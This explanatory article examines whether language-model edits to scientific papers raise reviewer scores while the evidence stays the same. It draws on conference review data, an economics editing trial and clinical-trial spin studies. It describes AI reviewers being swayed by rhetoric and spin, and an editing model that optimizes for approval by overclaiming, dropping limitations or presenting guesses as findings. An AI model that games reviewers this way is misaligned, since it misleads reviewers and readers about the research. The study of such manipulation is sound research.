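# Rewriting scientific papers with language models so that they look better while the science stays the same

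## What reviewers judge and what an editing model can change

A language model (LLM) is an AI system that reads and writes text in response to instructions. Researchers use these models to edit their papers before submitting them. Much of this is ordinary copy-editing, but a model can also rewrite how a paper describes its findings, how new they are and how widely they hold, without changing any method, number or figure. If readers then rate the research more highly, the cause is the writing or chance, since the research is the same. Several groups have run experiments to find out how often this happens, with which readers, and how much the ratings rise.

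The readers who matter most are peer reviewers, who know the field, read a new paper and advise on whether to publish it. In computer science, the main venues are conferences rather than journals. Much of the evidence comes from machine-learning conferences, partly because one of the biggest makes its reviews public.

### Who reads a paper and what they score

That conference is the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Reviewers write a review of a paper and give it scores. They then discuss the paper with its authors and with each other, and may change their scores. An area chair, a more senior researcher who oversees a batch of papers, weighs the reviews and recommends a decision. In a retrospective on its reviewing, ICLR (2026) counted 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers, a little under four reviews per paper. It accepted 27.4% of the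 submissions.

In its 2026 reviewer guide, ICLR tells reviewers to answer four questions before making a recommendation: what problem the paper tackles, whether the approach is well motivated and well placed in the literature, whether the paper supports its claims, and how significant the work is. Reviewers judge whether results support a claim mostly from the evidence. Motivation and significance are harder to judge from a table of results, so reviewers rely more on the authors' account of them.

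Reviewers also give numerical scores. The *2024 Reviewer Guidelines* of NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, define three scores that ICLR has also used, each from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent). Soundness covers the technical claims, the methods, and whether the evidence supports the central claims. Presentation covers writing style, clarity, and how well the paper describes its relation to earlier work. Contribution covers the importance of the questions, the originality of the ideas or their execution, and the value of the results to other researchers. For 2026, NeurIPS lists its criteria as quality, clarity, significance and originality, which largely overlap with these three scores.

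Reviewers also give an overall rating, which affects how papers are sorted more than any other score. ICLR has changed its rating scale more than once. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) reproduces the wording used from 2023 to 2025, and *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) reproduces the 2026 wording.

| Meaning | 2023–2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong reject | 1 | 0 |
| Reject, not good enough | 3 | 2 |
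| Marginally below the acceptance threshold | 5 | 4 |
| Marginally above the acceptance threshold | 6 | 6 |
| Accept, good paper | 8 | 8 |
| Strong accept, worth highlighting | 10 | 10 |

A "one-point gain" in review scores means little unless the reader knows the scale, because the spacing between scores varies. A reviewer who crosses the threshold raises the score by one point on the older scale, from 5 to 6, but by two points on the 2026 scale. ICLR switched to four levels for 2027.

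A small change in ratings can decide whether a paper is accepted, because many ratings are close to the acceptance threshold. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, found that by 2025 six in ten first-round ratings were a 5 or a 6. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, modelled ICLR 2026 as a conference that accepts the papers with the highest mean rating. In that model, about 30% of decisions would flip if one randomly chosen reviewer changed their rating by one level. The true figure is probably lower, because real area chairs do more than average the scores.

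Kitch and Shah also estimated how scores on the three criteria relate to the overall rating. Contribution accounted for 47% of the predictive power, followed by soundness and then presentation. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) also ranks contribution above soundness. The criteria also reinforce one another. An extra point on one criterion was associated with an overall rating about 0.4 points higher when the other two were scored 1 or 2, and about 1.2 points higher when they were scored 3 or 4.

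An edit that raises only the presentation score should therefore raise the overall rating modestly. An edit that persuades reviewers to rate the contribution higher could raise it more, especially if the paper is already decent. However, these expectations are based on patterns in completed review forms, and some reviewers may well choose the overall rating first and fill in the other scores to match.

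### How far AI has entered reviewing

An AI reviewer is a language model that receives a paper, usually with a venue's review form, and writes a review, which in most experiments includes scores. The largest official trial so far took place at AAAI-26, the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that all 22,977 papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The system examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in turn, using a code interpreter and web search for some steps. It reviewed all the papers in under a day, for less than a dollar each.

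The AI reviews at AAAI contained no scores or recommendations. In a later survey, authors and committee members preferred them to the human reviews on six of nine criteria, including detecting technical errors, although answering was voluntary. Only 13.8% of the committee members who answered said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. AAAI is continuing the pilot for 2027, again without ratings, and assigned reviewers will see the AI review only after submitting their own.

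Impressing AAAI's system therefore doesn't directly raise a paper's score. At ICLR, impressing a model could, because some reviewers there appear to have submitted model-written reviews, including the ratings. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, ran a detector made by the company Pangram on the ICLR 2026 reviews. It labelled 15,899 reviews (21%) as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. Scores rose with the amount of AI in the review.

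The 21% estimate is open to question because Pangram sells the detector and the error rates in Emi's post are the company's own. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) reports an outside test of several detectors on reviews that people had written years before ChatGPT and a model had then polished. Pangram's detector labelled 3.1% of these reviews as AI-written. Even if every human reviewer at ICLR had polished with a model, that error rate would still leave the true share at about 19%. The bigger doubt concerns reviews in which a person supplied the main points and a model wrote them up. Saha and colleagues think the 21% probably includes some reviews with only partial AI involvement. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* now requires reviewers who use a model to submit their own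 original assessment as well.

Using Emi's labels, *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) found that 8,015 of the 19,490 papers under review had at least one human review and at least one fully AI-generated one.

The case for using AI reviewers has become stronger. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared reviews by Claude Opus 4.8 with 134 reviews by well-paid academic experts, on 124 papers. A second AI model, judging blind, preferred the AI reviews on every measure, and former journal editors who judged a sample agreed. The AI reviews also made incorrect claims at about a third of the rate of the human reviews. Both sets of reviewers read the manuscripts as submitted, however, and a reviewer who writes excellent comments on such papers can still be easy to sway with a paper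 rewritten to appeal to that reviewer.

### Evidence, exposition and framing

To test whether writing alone changes a judgement, an experimenter has to decide what counts as writing. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (Yang, Sha and colleagues, 2026) divides a paper into three zones, and this division is also useful outside that experiment.

Yang and colleagues do not let the editing model change the evidence, which includes data, tables, figures, equations, proofs and numerical results. The model may reword and reorder the technical exposition, meaning the description of the methods and the analysis of the results, but must keep its factual content. It may rewrite the framing, which covers the abstract, introduction, related work, discussion and conclusion, where authors explain what is new, how widely the result applies and why it matters. Even there, it may not make scientific claims that the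 original paper does not support.

A presentation-only edit is any change to a paper's wording, order or framing that does not change its evidence. The editing model is the language model that makes these edits.

A program can confirm that two versions of a paper contain the same tables, but deciding whether a new sentence in the discussion goes beyond those tables takes judgement, often an expert's. Facts about the evidence also sometimes appear only in the prose. If a single sentence in the analysis warns that a difference might be due to chance, an edit that drops it leaves every number unchanged but removes information readers need to interpret those numbers.

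### One result, edited seven ways

In an invented study, researchers propose a way of training image classifiers that gives extra weight to pictures the classifier keeps getting wrong, and they test it on two photo datasets. Accuracy rises from 80.0% to 82.1% on the first and from 71.0% to 71.3% on the second, an average gain of 1.2 points. Repeated runs of the same method on the second dataset differ by about half a point, so the 0.3-point gain there could easily be luck. Training takes 40% longer. An earlier paper had used the same weighting for text, but nobody had tried it on images.

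An editing model could revise this paper in at least seven ways, listed roughly from the lightest edit to the heaviest. The wordings in the middle column keep to what the study found, while those on the right mislead or go beyond it.

| Kind of edit | Accurate | Misleading or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar and wording | "improves accuracy by 1.2 points on average over two datasets" | "improves accuracy by 1.2%" |
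| Reordering | The average opens the abstract and the warning about luck closes it | The warning moves to an appendix |
| Tone | "a useful gain of 1.2 points" | "a consistent gain of 1.2 points" |
| Emphasis on results | "gains of 2.1 and 0.3 points" | "gains of up to 2.1 points", with the second dataset only in a table |
| Novelty and scope | "the first use of this weighting for images, tested on two photo datasets" | "a new, general way to train classifiers" |
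| Limitations | "Two datasets are too few to show that the gain is general, and training takes 40% longer" | "Further datasets are a natural next step" |
| Added interpretation | "The method may help the classifier ignore backgrounds; we did not test this" | "The gain shows that the classifier has learned to ignore backgrounds" |

Correcting grammar is the safest change in the table, though a careless correction can still do damage. For example, the average starting accuracy was 75.5%, so a gain of 1.2 points is a relative rise of about 1.6%, and changing "1.2 points" to "1.2%" would misstate it. Reordering keeps every fact in the paper, but reviewers may miss facts moved to the supplementary material, which NeurIPS, for one, does not require them to read.

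Changing a single adjective to adjust the tone can make a claim false. "Useful" expresses an opinion, but "consistent" describes the data, and it is false here because the second dataset shows no reliable gain. Deleting a hedge, which is a word or phrase that limits a claim, such as "may" or "in this setting", can also turn a guess about other photo datasets into an assertion about them.

Emphasis is the difficult case, because "gains of up to 2.1 points" is true but gives someone who reads only the abstract the wrong idea of how well the method works. Medical researchers call it spin when reporting makes results look better than the data warrant without stating a false number.

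Overclaiming is easier to see when it concerns novelty or scope. The weighting itself is not new, because the earlier paper on text already used it, and two sets of photographs cannot establish anything general about classifiers. Reviewers do catch claims that go beyond the results. One of the sample reviews in ICLR's guide lists such a claim among a paper's faults.

Edits to a paper's limitations usually remove information. If the limitations are replaced with "Further datasets are a natural next step", the reader no longer learns that the evidence is thin or that training costs more. Authors have less incentive to write this way than they tend to assume, at least according to reviewer instructions. NeurIPS told its 2024 reviewers to reward authors for being open about limitations, not to punish them.

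The claim about backgrounds is the clearest failure, because none of the study's experiments examined backgrounds. It would be ordinary scientific discussion if it were labeled as a guess, but presenting it as a finding makes it a fabrication, even though the numbers reported alongside it are real.

An edit can misstate the results by accident as early as the grammar row, and an editing model that optimizes for approval can do so in every row from tone downwards. None of the seven wordings on the right changes a table or a figure, so a program that compared only tables and figures would pass them all.

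### What a higher score can mean

Let *E* stand for a paper's evidence, *P* for its original presentation and *P′* for the edited one, and let *S* be the score a reviewer gives. The gain in apparent quality is

*gain* = *S*(*E*, *P′*) − *S*(*E*, *P*).

Both versions of a paper report the same evidence, so a gain in score cannot reflect better research. Experimenters estimate the gain by scoring both versions under the same conditions, taking the difference, and averaging over many papers. This pairing removes differences in quality between papers and in generosity between reviewers. The differences between reviewers are large. In simulations by Baumann and colleagues, who call this kind of automated rewriting "paper laundering", AI reviewers built on GPT and Claude gave mean scores of 7.3 and 6.1, while human reviewers gave 4.3. If a human gave the original a 5 and an AI gave the edited version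 a 7, the difference would therefore not be evidence that editing raised the score.

Part of any positive difference may be noise, because reviewers of the same paper disagree a great deal. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that two underlying readings of one ICLR 2027 paper correlate at only 0.19. In their 2025 data, the ratings of a single paper had a variance of about 2.05. If one reviewer scores the original and another independently scores the edited version, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 2 points, so a one-point rise on a single paper is almost no evidence that the edit helped. Over 100 papers, the uncertainty in the average difference shrinks to about 0.2 points, and an average rise of one point would be hard to dismiss as noise.

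AI reviewers vary from run to run too, so Yang and colleagues collect several independent reviews of each version. This noise is a bigger problem when somebody makes many edited versions and keeps the one with the highest score. If eight versions are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest score will on average be about 1.4 points too high. Only new reviews of the chosen version can show whether it is really better.

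Easier reading can also raise a score. The reviewer understands the method sooner, finds the results where they should be and gives the paper credit for it. Review forms provide for this credit, with a presentation score at ICLR and a clarity criterion at NeurIPS, and Yang and colleagues accept that reviewers may reward clearer writing. How much credit is appropriate depends on the reviewers' instructions. The form used by the AI reviewers in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) ruled out a 6 for a paper that was merely coherent, plausible or well written, so good prose alone should not lift a weak paper above the threshold.

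The last possibility is that the edit changed what the reviewer believes about the research. Suppose a reviewer gives the original version of the invented study a contribution score of 2, and gives a 3 to the edited version, which describes the method as a new, general way to train classifiers. The method and the two datasets are the same, but the reviewer now believes the method applies more widely than anyone has shown.

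Of the three, only a changed belief about novelty or soundness is an error about the science. A reviewer who rewards readable prose has judged the prose correctly. Noise can get a good paper rejected, but it would exist without any edit, doesn't consistently raise or lower scores, and averages out over enough papers. A changed belief does not average out if edits keep pushing it the same way, and authors can cause it deliberately.

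The reviewer may instead have been mistaken before the edit. If the original text never mentioned that nobody had tried the weighting on images, a reviewer could reasonably have thought the study repeated old work, and an edit that added this fact would have corrected the mistake. The same evidence cannot justify both scores, but the gain alone doesn't show which one was wrong. To find out, one has to check whether the edit's new wording was accurate.

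Experiments can partly separate the effects of noise, easier reading and changed beliefs on review scores. Sending the unedited paper through review a second time gives a measure of noise. Correcting only the grammar gives a rough estimate of how much readability raises scores, and any further gain from a heavier rewrite is more likely to come from changed beliefs. The separate criterion scores also help, since a rise in presentation alone suggests easier reading, while a rise in contribution or soundness suggests another cause. This evidence is imperfect because a reviewer who enjoyed a paper may score it higher on every criterion.

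## Economists judging papers before and after language editing

Feld, Lines and Ross (2024), in *Writing matters*, tested directly how much readability affects experts' opinion of research. They had human editors improve the prose of 30 economics papers without changing the research, and looked at whether 30 economists thought better of it. The economists judged the papers in 2021, before ChatGPT, so they had little reason to suspect that a language model had been used.

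### What the editors changed

The papers came from 22 PhD students at New Zealand universities, who received free editing in return for the use of their drafts. Only four were native English speakers. The students had spent an average of eight months on each paper. They had submitted some to conferences or journals, but no journal had accepted any.

Two editors from Write Limited, a New Zealand consultancy that helps organisations write plainly, worked on each paper. One improved the structure, for example by rearranging the introduction, and the other then polished sentences and words. Together they spent an average of six hours per paper. The student answered their questions and checked that the edits hadn't changed the meaning.

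The editors followed a written brief that aimed to make each paper easier to understand for an expert with ten minutes to evaluate it. They therefore concentrated on the title, abstract and introduction, and made the rest easier to skim. They checked that each abstract gave the research question, the method and the main findings. They gave the introduction separate paragraphs for the motivation, the results and the contribution to the literature, among other things. They preferred short, familiar words, cut unnecessary ones and put the main results at the start of the results section.

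The editing went further than correcting grammar. Under the brief's heading "Remove hedging", the editors deleted qualifications that seemed unnecessary and kept those that prevent misunderstanding. The brief gives "all else equal" as an example of a phrase that writers don't always need, but in economics it can be a real condition on a result. An editor with no training in economics could easily cut it where it is needed.

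Feld and colleagues told both the editors and the students not to change the content, and they checked that the students had complied. Feld, the only economist among the three, took no part in the editing. These precautions make it unlikely that the research itself changed. Some claims may still have become slightly firmer, and the paper doesn't report how many hedges the editing removed.

### How the economists judged them

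Each of the 30 economists received ten papers, five in the original version and five different ones in the edited version. Five economists rated each version of a paper, and the analysis adjusted for differences between papers and for how generous each judge was. The economists did not know that anyone had edited the papers, and when asked at the end what the study was about, only six guessed that it concerned writing.

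All the economists had refereed for journals, and four were journal editors. The instructions suggested eight minutes per paper and allowed judges to read the abstract and introduction and skim the rest. The median time was 4.5 minutes. If the economists read the papers this way, they spent much of their time on the pages that the language editors had worked on hardest.

A separate group of 18 writing experts, including copywriters and technical writers, judged the prose in the same way. Their ratings show whether the editing improved the writing.

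### How much the ratings rose

The table gives the change from the original to the edited version. The first three rows are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely the ratings varied. One SD was about two points on the 0 to 10 scale. The other rows are in percentage points.

| Judgement | All 30 papers | 15 poorly written papers | 15 well-written papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing quality, by writing experts | +0.60 | +1.04 | +0.17 |
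| Writing quality, by economists | +0.20 | +0.40 | −0.01 |
| Overall paper quality, by economists | +0.20 | +0.29 | +0.12 |
| Chance of accepting the paper for a conference | +8.4 | +11.1 | +5.8 |
| Chance of rejecting it without sending it to referees | −5.1 | −6.0 | −4.2 |
| Chance of publication in a good journal | +4.1 | +5.1 | +3.0 |

The writing experts clearly preferred the edited papers, rating them 1.22 points higher for writing. They also noticed fewer mistakes in the edited papers and found the key messages more easily.

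The economists' ratings of overall quality rose by much less, about 0.4 points. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 0.02 to 0.39 SD, so the true effect could be close to zero or twice the estimate. The conference result is more certain, with an interval of roughly 3 to 14 percentage points. Economists rated how likely they would be to accept each paper for a hypothetical conference, and the average for the originals was 59%. *Writing Matters* (2022), a Marginal Revolution blog post that quotes an early draft of the study, has the same figures for overall quality and conference acceptance.

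The researchers filed a plan with the AEA RCT Registry (2021), a public register of economics trials. Its first outcome was the economists' rating of the writing, followed by overall paper quality, with the conference and journal questions as secondary outcomes. The writing rating rose by 0.20 SD but narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers had also planned to estimate how much a given improvement in writing raises a paper's rating, but only if the first outcome was significant, and the published paper has no such estimate. The trial therefore measures how six hours of professional editing changes a paper's ratings, and is weaker evidence of how much writing quality itself affects them.

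Badly written papers seem to have gained more from editing, as one would expect, since the editors had more to fix. Feld and colleagues split the papers into two groups of 15 based on the writing experts' ratings of the originals. For the well-written group, none of the economists' ratings changed by more than chance could explain. But the difference between the groups could also be due to chance. If editing helped both groups equally, their gains in overall quality would still differ by at least as much as they did here about 40% of the time.

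The gap between the groups is much bigger in the writing experts' ratings, but part of it is probably an artefact. The ratings used to put a paper in the poorly written group were also its "before" score, so a paper that happened to get three harsh readers would appear to improve even if the editors had done nothing. The economists' ratings don't have this problem because they weren't used to sort the papers.

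### Visible merit or a cue to competence

Economists thought more highly of the same research after it was edited, and there are two main explanations. Clear prose may have let them see merit that was already there. A reader with less than five minutes may never find the main result of a badly organised paper, and will probably mark it down. Alternatively, judges who could not check the analysis in that time may have taken fluent prose as a sign that somebody competent wrote the paper.

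Editing makes judgements more accurate under the first interpretation, but under the second it can mislead the judge, because the improved writing is a consultancy's work and isn't evidence of the author's ability as an economist.

Some psychological evidence suggests that ease of reading alone can affect how readers judge an author. In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, Oppenheimer (2006) asked Stanford undergraduates to rate authors' intelligence from short passages. When Oppenheimer replaced the long words in a sociology dissertation abstract with shorter synonyms, the average rating rose from 4.3 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. Another experiment changed only the font of an essay. Students who read it in a hard-to-read font gave the author 4.0, against 4.5 for those who read it in Times New Roman. The questionnaire used the same font throughout, so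 that students would attribute the choice to the experimenter. They apparently still took their difficulty in reading as a sign that the author was less intelligent.

The effect reversed when the cause of the difficulty was obvious. Students who read a page printed with low toner rated the author as more intelligent than those who read a clean copy. Oppenheimer attributes this to overcorrection. The experiments were small, with 27 to 85 students each, and the first two differences are only borderline significant. Oppenheimer also warns that experts might react differently, because they read their field's jargon easily and may take its absence as a sign that the writer is an outsider.

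An older experiment fits that warning. In *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige*, Armstrong (1980) rewrote the conclusions of four management papers at different levels of difficulty and asked 32 management academics how competent the research was. They rated the simplified versions lower than the originals. Feld and colleagues point out that their own trial used more papers, professional editors and full texts instead of extracts, and that attitudes to plain writing have changed since 1980.

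The two edits also differed greatly in strength. Armstrong describes the simplified passages as much easier to read than the easiest management journals. In the economics trial, editing lowered the introductions by only 0.6 of a school grade on a standard readability formula, from 15.3 to 14.7, and they remained hard to read. If readers use prose to judge competence, they presumably compare it with how competent people in the field normally write. Moderate editing could then raise a rating, while drastic simplification could lower it. Clarity alone does not easily explain Armstrong's result, though four passages are weak evidence for any general conclusion.

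*Preliminary evidence of linguistic bias in academic reviewing* (Politzer-Ahles, Girolamo and Ghali, 2020) also reports some evidence that scholars may rate the science in an abstract lower when the language departs from standard academic English, though the results were statistically inconclusive. Such a bias would be unfair to many authors writing in a second language.

The economics trial's best evidence that editing made the papers clearer is that the writing experts found the key messages more easily in the edited versions. These experts were not economists, and nobody tested whether the economists had understood more. Ryba, Doubleday and colleagues (2021), in *Better Writing in Scientific Publications Builds Reader Confidence and Understanding*, tested understanding in 170 science undergraduates, who read abstracts written at four levels of difficulty. Students answered 58% of questions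 correctly after the easiest version, 48% after the hardest and about 40% after each of the two in between, yet their confidence that they had understood rose with each easier version.

Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2023), in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers’ Resumes Increases Hires*, tried to separate the two explanations with a much larger experiment on 480,948 people joining an online job market. Half of them, chosen at random, had access to a tool that flagged errors in their profiles and suggested corrections. Employers hired this group 8% more often. They also rated the group no lower after the work ended, though lower ratings would be expected if polished writing had merely fooled them.

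Wiles and colleagues conclude that better writing helped employers recognise ability, but they acknowledge that employers may instead be wrong to treat writing as a sign of ability. If writing doesn't indicate ability, employers who rely on it would choose no worse when a tool made good writing easier to fake. The follow-up is therefore good evidence that writing wasn't a reliable signal in that market, but weaker evidence that employers weren't using it as one.

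The economics trial has no comparable follow-up. The larger gains for poorly written papers don't show whether editing raised ratings by making the research clearer or by making the writer seem more competent, because fixing more problems should do more of both. Weak research would provide a better test. Clear prose should expose its flaws and lower some ratings, whereas seeming competent would raise ratings regardless. The test would need an independent measure of each paper's quality, such as reports from referees who had studied it for hours.

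Ratings may also have increased partly because the economists gave credit for the writing itself, since they rated "the quality of the paper" and were not told to ignore the prose. Feld and colleagues argue that writing is an important part of a paper's quality and that gatekeepers perhaps should not ignore it.

### A baseline for copy-editing by a model

The 0.2 SD effect comes from rough drafts by students, and experienced authors probably have less to gain from an editor. The economists also read the papers very quickly. A referee who spends a day on a paper has time to work out the argument even when the prose is bad, so I expect the effect to be smaller in full peer review. However, conference committees and journal editors make many decisions about as quickly as the economists in this trial. All the papers were in economics, and only 30 of the 167 economists the researchers contacted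 took part.

The authors had a financial interest in the outcome. Lines and Ross work for Write Limited, which was paid 250 New Zealand dollars for each paper it edited, and Feld occasionally works as a freelance language editor. The registered plan, outside judges and public data make it less likely that this interest affected the results.

Even so, the trial is a useful baseline for copy-editing by a language model. The editors did roughly what many authors now ask a model to do, and they didn't know enough economics to improve the research. The trial randomly assigned which version each expert saw. The result suggests that a careful language edit raises scores by around 0.4 points on a 0 to 10 scale when human experts read quickly. If a model's rewrite raises scores from similar readers by much more than that, it has probably done more than tidy the prose.

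Unlike these editors, a model can draw on a good deal of economics, so it can change a claim in ways that they could not, and an author in a hurry may skip the check that the students made. In 2021 polished English usually meant that an author wrote well, had taken trouble or had paid for help. Now that anyone can get it from a model, experts who treated polish as a sign of competence have reason to discount it, as the students did when they could see that the printer was to blame. Any part of the gain that came from readers finding the results more easily should remain.

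## Clinical trial abstracts with and without spin

The editors in the economics trial tried to leave the authors' claims alone, whereas spin changes them. Medical researchers have spent more than a decade measuring its effect on readers. Clinical trials suit this research because their authors name a primary outcome in advance, such as survival after one year, and the trial is judged mainly on it. If the treatment makes no statistically significant difference to that outcome, meaning that chance could easily account for the difference, anyone can check whether the authors admit it in their conclusion.

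*Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (JAMA, 2010) defined spin in such trials as reporting that highlights a benefit despite the non-significant primary outcome, or distracts readers from non-significant results. The definition doesn't depend on motive, so authors who sincerely believe in their treatment can spin its results too. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) cites manual audits that found spin in 47% to 71% of the abstracts of trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis, depending on the medical field.

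### Three ways to spin the same trial

Suppose researchers compare a new migraine drug with an older one. They give each drug to 50 patients, and the primary outcome is the number of migraine days per month after 12 weeks. Both groups start with an average of 12.0. The average falls to 9.0 on the new drug and 9.4 on the older one. Patients on the new drug have 0.4 fewer migraine days, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.2 days worse to 2.0 days better (p = 0.62), so the trial has not shown that the new drug works better.

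The authors could stress a secondary outcome and write "The new drug significantly improved sleep." Sleep did come out better (p = 0.03), but it was one of five secondary outcomes. If the two drugs were equally good and the outcomes independent, at least one would still show a significant difference about 23% of the time. Highlighting a subgroup of patients who happened to do well has the same problem.

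They could instead stress the change within one group: "Patients on the new drug had three fewer migraine days a month (p < 0.001)." This compares the patients with themselves before treatment. Patients on the older drug also improved, by 2.6 days, and some of the improvement in both groups probably happened because people join migraine trials when their migraines are unusually bad. The researchers had a comparison group so that they could subtract such changes, but the three-day figure still includes them.

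Or they could present the null result as equivalence by writing, "The new drug was as effective as the older one." But a trial can fail to find a difference that exists. These results are compatible with a new drug that is 1.2 days worse. If the older drug prevents only 1.5 migraine days a month compared with a placebo, such a drug would hardly work at all. To claim equivalence, researchers have to decide beforehand how big a difference would matter, and then show that the whole confidence interval lies within that margin.

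Reviews of published trials have found all three. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* covers 93 heart trials with non-significant primary outcomes. In the results sections of their abstracts, 14% of the reports focused on significant secondary outcomes, 11% on subgroups and 9% on changes within a group. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* covers 71 trials of treatments for myeloma, a blood cancer. Five made unsupported claims of equivalence, and in 20 the authors described unfavourable results in optimistic terms such as "encouraging".

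### The SPIIN trial

The best-known test of how spin affects expert readers is the SPIIN trial, which Boutron and colleagues (2014) reported in *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*. They took published abstracts of cancer trials that spun a non-significant primary outcome and wrote a second version of each without the spin. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which later reused the material, reports that there were 30 pairs of abstracts, that the rewritten versions stayed within 25 words of the originals in length, and that neutral labels such as "treatment A" replaced the drug names.

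One pair of abstracts describes a trial in advanced breast cancer. The disease progressed at an 8% lower rate on treatment A than on comparator B, with a confidence interval from 26% lower to 14% higher. The published abstract called A "at least as effective" as B. The rewritten one called it "not more effective" and added some results that the original had left out, including the death rates.

The rewritten version isn't perfectly neutral either. The interval is wide enough that treatment A might well be somewhat better, but a reader could easily take "not more effective" as proof that it isn't. SPIIN therefore compares an optimistic account with a blunt one. It also tests more than wording, because the two versions gave partly different numbers from the same trial.

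The 300 participants were clinicians who had published or run trials or who reviewed French national grants. Each read one abstract, with or without spin, and did not know what the study was testing. They answered five questions on scales from 0 to 10. The average scores come from *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*, a report in the oncology newspaper The ASCO Post.

| Question | With spin | Without spin | Difference |
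|---|---|---|---|
| Would the treatment benefit patients? | 3.6 | 2.9 | +0.71 (p = 0.030) |
| How rigorous was the method? | 4.5 | 5.1 | −0.59 (p = 0.034) |
| How important is the study? | 4.6 | 4.9 | −0.38 (p = 0.18) |
| Do you want to read the full article? | 5.1 | 4.3 | +0.77 (p = 0.029) |
| Would another trial be interesting? | 4.8 | 4.2 | +0.64 (p = 0.061) |

Spin made the clinicians somewhat more hopeful about the treatment, but they stayed sceptical on average, with ratings well below the middle of the scale. The 95% confidence interval for the difference on the benefit question runs from 0.07 to 1.35, which implies an effect of roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, close to that of language editing on the economists' ratings.

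Perceived rigour dropped even though the underlying methods were the same. Perhaps some clinicians noticed that the authors were being evasive and trusted the study less, but still came away with a better impression of the drug. If peer reviewers react the same way, spin could raise a paper's contribution score and lower its soundness score, and the overall rating might barely change.

### Replications, including a null result

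A Japanese trial found that overstated conclusions had almost no effect on how beneficial physicians thought a treatment was. *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts* (Tsujimoto, Aoki and colleagues, 2019) describes the trial's design and analyses answers from 567 primary care physicians. When an original abstract did not report the primary outcome properly, the researchers added the missing information to both versions, so that only the conclusion was overstated. Physicians who read the overstated version rated the treatment 0.07 points higher out of 10 (95% confidence interval −0.28 to 0.42). They also rated the conclusion about one point less valid, so many of them had noticed the overstatement.

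Tsujimoto and colleagues found that 127 of the 286 physicians who read an overstated conclusion rated its validity at 5 or more out of 10. Physicians who had led clinical research were more likely to mark it down, but they also marked down sound conclusions, which suggests they were stricter in general rather than better at spotting spin.

Jankowski, Boutron and Clarke (2022), in *Influence of the statistical significance of results and spin on readers' interpretation*, showed 297 people an invented trial of two back-pain drugs and asked whether one drug was better than the other, on a scale from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). When the result was non-significant (p = 0.06), the median answer was 1 without spin and 6 with it, even though the spun abstract still contained the primary result and its p-value. This doesn't fit so well with the earlier null result, which suggests that spin works mainly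 by hiding the primary result and that a cheerful conclusion does little harm when readers can see the main number.

Most of these readers were students, however, and the spun version dropped the words "no statistically significant difference" and added favourable subgroup results. The plain version's median of 1 is also hard to defend, because the estimate favoured the drug and narrowly missed significance, so the sensible answer was somewhere in the middle. Its readers apparently took "not significant" to mean "no difference". When the result was significant (p = 0.04), the median was 7 with or without spin, but spin could hardly have raised a median that high.

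*The impact of spin on the interpretations of abstracts* (2026) reports a clinical psychology trial in which 190 clinicians and researchers read abstracts about behavioural treatments for depression. Spin raised perceived effectiveness by 0.53 points, with an interval from −0.01 to 1.07. The researchers conclude that there is no convincing support for an effect, but there is none for its absence either, because their Bayes factor of 1.8 means that the data fitted one hypothesis less than twice as well as the other. The estimate is close to SPIIN's, so the result is better read as a weak replication than as a contradiction. *Are physiotherapists on guard to spot spin?* (Khanpara and Prakash, 2021) summarises another trial, in which most physiotherapists missed the spin and removing it moderately lowered their confidence in the treatment.

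Spin seems to influence lay readers more. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news stories* (Boutron, Haneef and colleagues, 2019), patients and caregivers read news stories about drug studies. Spin raised the perceived benefit by 1.7 points for laboratory and animal studies, 1.8 for early trials without randomisation and 2.3 for late-stage randomised trials. Lack of expertise may not be the only reason for the larger effect, since these readers saw news stories rather than abstracts.

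### Language models reading the same abstracts

Yun and colleagues gave SPIIN's 30 pairs of abstracts to 22 language models and asked them the same five questions. On average, the models rated the treatment's benefit 3.38 points higher when the abstract contained spin, nearly five times the clinicians' difference of 0.71. All 22 models had a larger gap than the clinicians, and the models specialized for medical text did no better than the others.

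One published abstract reported that an examination of the cervix found more precancerous changes in women with mildly abnormal test results when a new technique was added. The version rewritten to remove the spin gave the result for all the women in the trial, where the difference was not significant. GPT-4o Mini scored the benefit at 7 from the published abstract and 3 from the rewritten one.

The clinicians' experience probably explains part of the contrast. Someone who has run cancer trials knows how often abstracts oversell a treatment, and can give the treatment a low score whatever the wording. The models appear to have taken both versions more literally, which would raise the score for a spun conclusion and lower it for a flat statement that the drug was not more effective. This is still a serious weakness in a model used to judge research.

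When asked to identify spin, the models averaged 67% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 97%. Yet even the models that detected spin more than 80% of the time were influenced by it more than the clinicians were. A model that can identify spin when asked evidently won't necessarily allow for it when answering other questions.

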